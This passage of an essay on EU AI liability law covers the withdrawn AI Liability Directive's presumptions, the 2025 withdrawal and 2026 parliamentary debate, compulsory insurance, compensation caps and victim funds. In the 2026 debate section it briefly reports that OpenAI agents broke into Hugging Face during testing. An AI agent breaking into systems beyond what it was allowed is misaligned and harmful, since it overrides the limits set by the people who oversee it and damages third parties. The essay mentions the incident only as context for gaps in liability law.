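Article 3 of the proposed directive covered evidence about systems that are high-risk under the AI Act. If a provider or user refused to hand it over, a court could order disclosure, provided the claimant had shown that her claim was plausible. The court would limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that he had breached the relevant duty of care unless he proved otherwise. This resembles the experts' logging rule but is narrower, since under finding 22 missing data could also lead to a presumption of causation.

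Article 4 addressed the link between a person's fault and what the AI system did. The court would presume this link if three conditions were met:

- The claimant had proved fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3, and the fault was a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the harm.

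For example, if a company ran a robot outside its permitted area and it injured someone there, the presumption could apply. Failing to file a document with an authority would not be enough. The European Commission added further limits. For a high-risk system, the presumption would not apply if the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise. For other systems, it would apply only if proof was excessively difficult. It would not apply to a private individual who only switched on a product and used it as intended.

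Under Article 8 of the Parliament's draft, the victim would not have needed to prove fault, whereas the directive would have required her to prove it, usually with the help of disclosure, before the court presumed that the fault had affected the machine. Under either text, she would have had to prove that the machine caused her harm. The directive would not have helped the surgical robot's patient, because the hospital had committed no fault.

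The Commission postponed strict liability. Five years after the deadline for member states to adopt the rules, it would review whether operators of certain systems should be liable without fault and have to carry insurance, "as suggested by the European Parliament". Member states would have had two years to adopt the rules, so the review would have come about seven years after the directive entered into force.

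Voss became the Parliament's rapporteur on the proposal, and work on it paused until the EU had adopted the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page on the file's progress, summarises an impact study that the Parliament's research service published in September 2024. The study recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and it discussed a mixture of fault and strict liability. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported that the directive was also meant to cover risks such as discrimination, which product liability leaves out. The study also suggested replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, which would have brought back the legal form the Parliament had wanted in 2020.

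### The withdrawal and the 2026 debate

While the proposal was pending, Voss defended it as a way to harmonise 27 sets of national rules. But Stieffatre, in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, quotes him as saying that if it could not create added value, "we will consider dropping it".

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal. Its stated reason was "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US Vice President, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have played a part, but the proposal's prospects were already poor.

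Voss reacted angrily to the withdrawal, calling it a "strategic mistake" and predicting "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech" (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). He added that fragmented national rules would suffocate European start-ups. He and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, then asked the Commission to revive the directive in updated form in its next package to simplify digital law, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

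Other members were less supportive of the proposal. In May 2025 the internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission withdrew it on 6 October. On 3 December the legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

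The argument resumed in 2026, partly because AI agents had begun causing harm during testing. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. In a plenary debate on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover testing and development. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook, and that supporters of more regulation were living on "a completely different planet".

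The gap Van Sparrentak had identified is real, because the AI Act provides for fines but not compensation, and the new Product Liability Directive is of little use against a model that its developer has never put on the market. Article 8 might have covered such a case, since a developer that runs its own agents would probably count as an operator and could not argue in its defence that they acted autonomously. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" for the withdrawal and said the same two laws cover certain aspects of liability.

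In the same debate Voss, who did not side with Kokalari, proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market, notification of incidents and liability requirements. Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026) reported that a month before the debate he had criticised the Commission for responding too slowly to AI's safety risks and called the implementation of the AI Act inadequate. In an interview for Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, counted Voss among the members pointing to gaps in the law. In 2020 Voss had complained that people dwelt too much on the risks of AI. By late 2026 he still wanted companies to be liable for harm, but he also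 wanted inspectors to test their systems before release.

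## Insurance, compensation limits and funds

The experts wanted legislators to decide for each technology whether operators must carry insurance. The Parliament wanted to require insurance for every high-risk AI system, but also to limit how much victims could recover.

### The duty to insure

EU law already requires liability insurance for motor vehicles, aircraft and passenger ships. According to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, lawyers usually justify such rules as a way to protect victims in case the liable person is insolvent, while economists justify them as a way to make those who run a risky activity bear its full cost. For example, a start-up with €50,000 that flies heavy drones over a city can lose no more than that in a lawsuit, so without insurance it has too little reason to be careful.

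Under finding 33, compulsory insurance becomes more suitable the more frequent or severe the potential harm is and the less likely it is that the operator could pay for it. The experts considered transport, hazardous activities and certain professions good candidates. But they warned against automatically requiring insurance for an activity. Some operators can pay from their own funds, and insurers may refuse to cover a new technology because they cannot calculate the risk. If the law then requires proof of insurance, nobody can use the technology. The experts suggested capping liability or accepting other financial security instead of insurance. Faure (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Compulsory Insurance*, similarly argued that compulsory cover makes sense only where an activity may cause serious damage and could lead to insolvency.

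Article 4 of the European Parliament's draft regulation requires insurance for every listed system. The frontend operator must insure the system's operation, and the backend operator must insure its services through business or product liability insurance. Existing compulsory insurance counts if it covers the amounts in the regulation, so the owner of a self-driving car might not need a second policy. The final text also counts voluntary corporate insurance funds, which Voss's draft did not.

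The draft meets part of the experts' test because its annex would limit compulsory insurance to systems with a significant potential for harm. It does not address whether the operator could pay without insurance or could buy a policy. It also contains no penalty for failing to insure, and it gives victims no direct claim against the insurer, which the experts thought they might need for risks similar to road traffic.

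### Whether insurers would offer cover

In the European Parliament's draft report, Voss wrote that if operators needed a new type of insurance, the market would "offer a fitting solution". Paragraph 25 of the adopted resolution, however, warns that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would probably lead to uniform policies with disproportionately high premiums, and that operators would choose the cheapest cover rather than the best.

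The Parliament's answer was mainly better data. Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, which hardly exist for new technologies. Recital 21 therefore relies on access to the data the machines generate and on a duty to provide good documentation. Recital 22 calls on the Commission to develop policies with the insurance industry, and for an investigation into whether insurance could be linked to the product instead of the responsible person. According to paragraph 24, uncertainty should not make premiums prohibitively high, but no article prevents this. If no insurer would cover a listed drone, its operator would have to ground it or break the law, the outcome the experts had warned about.

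Insurers opposed the plan before and after the vote. In August 2020, Insurance Europe (2020), a federation whose members account for about 95% of European premium income, argued that the EU needed new AI rules only where existing law left gaps. According to Madongo's *EU Insurers Push Back On 'Premature' Mandatory AI Plans* (2020), a European insurers' association objected two days after the vote that there was too little data on the technology. Insurance Europe added in *New paper outlines European insurance industry positions on liability and artificial intelligence* (2021) that compulsory insurance could make AI harder to insure.

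In January 2025, Insurance Europe explained this argument more fully while calling for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, whose review clause had left open the possibility of compulsory insurance. It argued that compulsory cover works when risks are similar, data are plentiful, insurers compete for the business and they can buy enough reinsurance (insurance for insurers), and that AI has too many different uses to meet these conditions. The federation also feared that operators would take fewer precautions if they knew an insurer would pay, and that they would be hard to identify because AI has no equivalent of a vehicle register.

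Insurers have an interest in choosing what they cover. Their objections also apply more strongly to compulsory insurance for AI in general than to compulsory insurance for a short list of systems like the one Voss proposed. A self-driving car appears in a vehicle register, and its owner needs motor insurance anyway. Recruitment software would be much harder to insure, and the Parliament's definition of high risk could have included it.

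*The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025), an article in an insurance journal, found that the new EU rules on AI could help insurers assess risks but could also make those risks less predictable, because of uncertainty about the law and causation. It also warned of moral hazard, where insured operators take less care, and adverse selection, where the operators most likely to cause accidents are the keenest to buy cover. Compulsory insurance should reduce adverse selection, because careful operators have to buy it too, but it does nothing about moral hazard. The experts' proposal to let the insurer recover money from the person who caused the harm would help reduce moral hazard.

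The market has not closed the gap in the way Voss expected, at least in the United States. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks. A week later, Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement product from state-licensed insurers. Other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reports a think tank's warning that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have begun to state expressly that they cover AI. These reports concern commercial policies outside the EU, so they are weak evidence about self-driving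 cars in Europe, but they support the experts' advice to check that cover exists before requiring it.

### Compensation limits

Article 5 of the European Parliament's draft limits compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm. If several people suffer harm from the same operation of the same system and their combined claims exceed the limit, each receives proportionally less.

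If a listed delivery drone crashed into a café terrace and injured three people, with losses of €1.2 million, €0.8 million and €2 million, the total would be €4 million. That is twice the €2 million limit, so each person would receive half of their loss: €0.6 million, €0.4 million and €1 million. They would have recovered everything under Voss's draft, which set the limits for one operation at €10 million for death or injury and €2 million for property.

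The lower figure may partly result from poor drafting. Voss's limits applied to all the victims together. The final Article 5(1) refers to the harm of "an affected person", which suggests that each victim has a separate limit of €2 million, and Recital 16 supports this reading. But the committee kept Voss's pro-rata rule, which caps the combined compensation at the same amounts. Under that rule, the three people on the terrace have to share €2 million. Another apparent mistake, also inherited from Voss, is that Article 6 places compensation for non-fatal injuries within the limit for property damage. Read literally, Article 6 would halve the maximum to €1 million.

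Recital 16 says that the ceiling should be significantly lower than that of the 1985 Product Liability Directive, because the directive's ceiling applies to a number of products or a whole product line with the same defect, while the regulation's applies to a single operation. This makes sense for a single delivery robot but not for an autonomous traffic management system, which was also on Voss's list. If one failure of such a system seriously injured 20 people, they would receive an average of €100,000 each.

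The Expert Group did not propose a figure. It noted that strict liability laws often contain caps, which can make a risk easier to insure, and said legislators should adjust them regularly. It mainly wanted comparable risks to be treated alike, so the victim of a self-driving car should face a cap only if the victim of an ordinary car does. The Parliament's fixed limits could give the victim of a self-driving car less than national traffic law gives someone with the same injuries from an ordinary car. They also conflict with Recital 5 of the Parliament's draft, which states that victims need a right to "full compensation".

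A victim whose losses exceed the limit might try to recover the rest by proving that the operator was careless. The Expert Group wanted strict liability to leave such claims intact. Article 2 of the draft preserves claims based on contract, product liability and several other areas of law, but it does not mention ordinary fault liability, so it is unclear whether the victim could bring such a claim. National law sets the amount for unlisted systems, so in a country without a cap, a person injured by a less dangerous, unlisted system could recover more than the victim of a listed one, unless the operator could prove that he had been careful.

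If the victim also has a contractual claim against the operator, the regulation provides no compensation for property damage or immaterial harm below €500. A robotaxi passenger whose €400 phone breaks in a crash would have to rely on her contract, while a pedestrian with the same loss could claim under the regulation.

### Immaterial harm and damage to data

For injuries, Article 6 covers medical costs, lost earnings and the cost of increased needs. If the victim dies, it also covers funeral costs and maintenance for anyone they had a legal duty to support, including an unborn child. It does not mention pain and suffering. The experts proposed no common rule on this either, but their principle of parity would allow compensation for it wherever comparable strict liability laws do.

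Voss had excluded immaterial harm because he thought existing law on discrimination, consumer protection and data protection dealt with it better. The European Parliament included it if significant. Under Recital 16, the victim must have suffered considerable detriment, an objective impairment of her personal interests and an economic loss, which a court could calculate from her past average revenue. If a listed system falsely labelled a self-employed accountant a fraudster and she lost half her clients, she could claim for the lost income but not for the humiliation alone. In paragraph 19, the Parliament nevertheless asked the Commission to study whether including immaterial harm was necessary and compatible with national law.

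The experts paid more attention to data. People now keep much of their property in digital form, but it was unclear whether the 1985 directive covered damage to data. Treating data as physical property would not work, because people constantly access and change data that others control, and a general ban on doing so could create excessive liability.

Finding 32 therefore allows liability for damaged data in four situations:

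- The person responsible broke a contract, for example by failing to secure a customer's cloud storage.
- The damage interfered with a property right, such as ownership of the hard disk that held the data.
- The conduct broke a criminal law or another binding rule meant to prevent such damage.
- The person intended to cause harm.

A neighbour who carelessly breaks someone's computer is liable for the files on it because he has damaged the owner's property. If he carelessly damages a cloud company's server, a customer who loses her files has a much less certain claim because she does not own the server. A hacker who deletes the same files would be liable to her because he has committed a crime. The Parliament's draft does not mention damage to data, so a victim would have to argue that her files were property or that losing them was significant immaterial harm.

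### Time limits for claims

The Expert Group saw no general need to change national time limits on claims, but it noted that a short limit could expire before the victim discovered that the technology had caused her harm. Spain allowed only one year, while other countries allowed three to six.

Article 7 of the European Parliament's draft would give victims of listed systems far more time to claim. For death or injury, they would have 30 years from the date of the harm. For property damage and immaterial harm, the limit would be 10 years from the damage or economic loss, or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ended first. If a cleaning robot weakened a wall in 2030 and the wall collapsed in 2055, the owner would have until 2060 to claim. Such long periods make the risk harder to insure, because an insurer may have to pay for an accident decades after collecting the premium.

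### Compensation funds

The experts saw no need for new kinds of funds if the liability rules worked properly, except where the law requires insurance. In those cases, they said a fund should compensate victims when the technology that harmed them is uninsured or unidentified, as funds already do for road accidents under the EU's Motor Insurance Directive. The experts also suggested treating people seriously injured by cybercrime like victims of violent crime, who can receive compensation under national schemes without identifying the offender.

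In 2017 the Parliament had considered a general fund for all smart autonomous robots, but paragraph 25 of its 2020 resolution rejects a publicly funded EU mechanism for filling gaps in insurance. Voss had called such schemes an unnecessary burden on taxpayers and complained that people used hypothetical scenarios to lobby for them. Recital 22 only encourages member states to set up temporary funds in exceptional cases, such as an event with many victims whose losses far exceed the limits. States could also create funds for harm caused by a system that was uninsured because the Commission had not yet classified it as high-risk. The three people on the café terrace might recover their missing €2 million from a temporary fund, but only if their government chose to create one.

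A pedestrian injured by a hacked self-driving car would probably receive compensation under either approach, though only the experts' scheme would use public money. The difference matters more for a cyclist hit by a drone that flies away before anyone can identify it. The experts' fund would compensate her, but under the draft regulation she would have no operator to sue, and neither kind of fund in Recital 22 is meant for her case.
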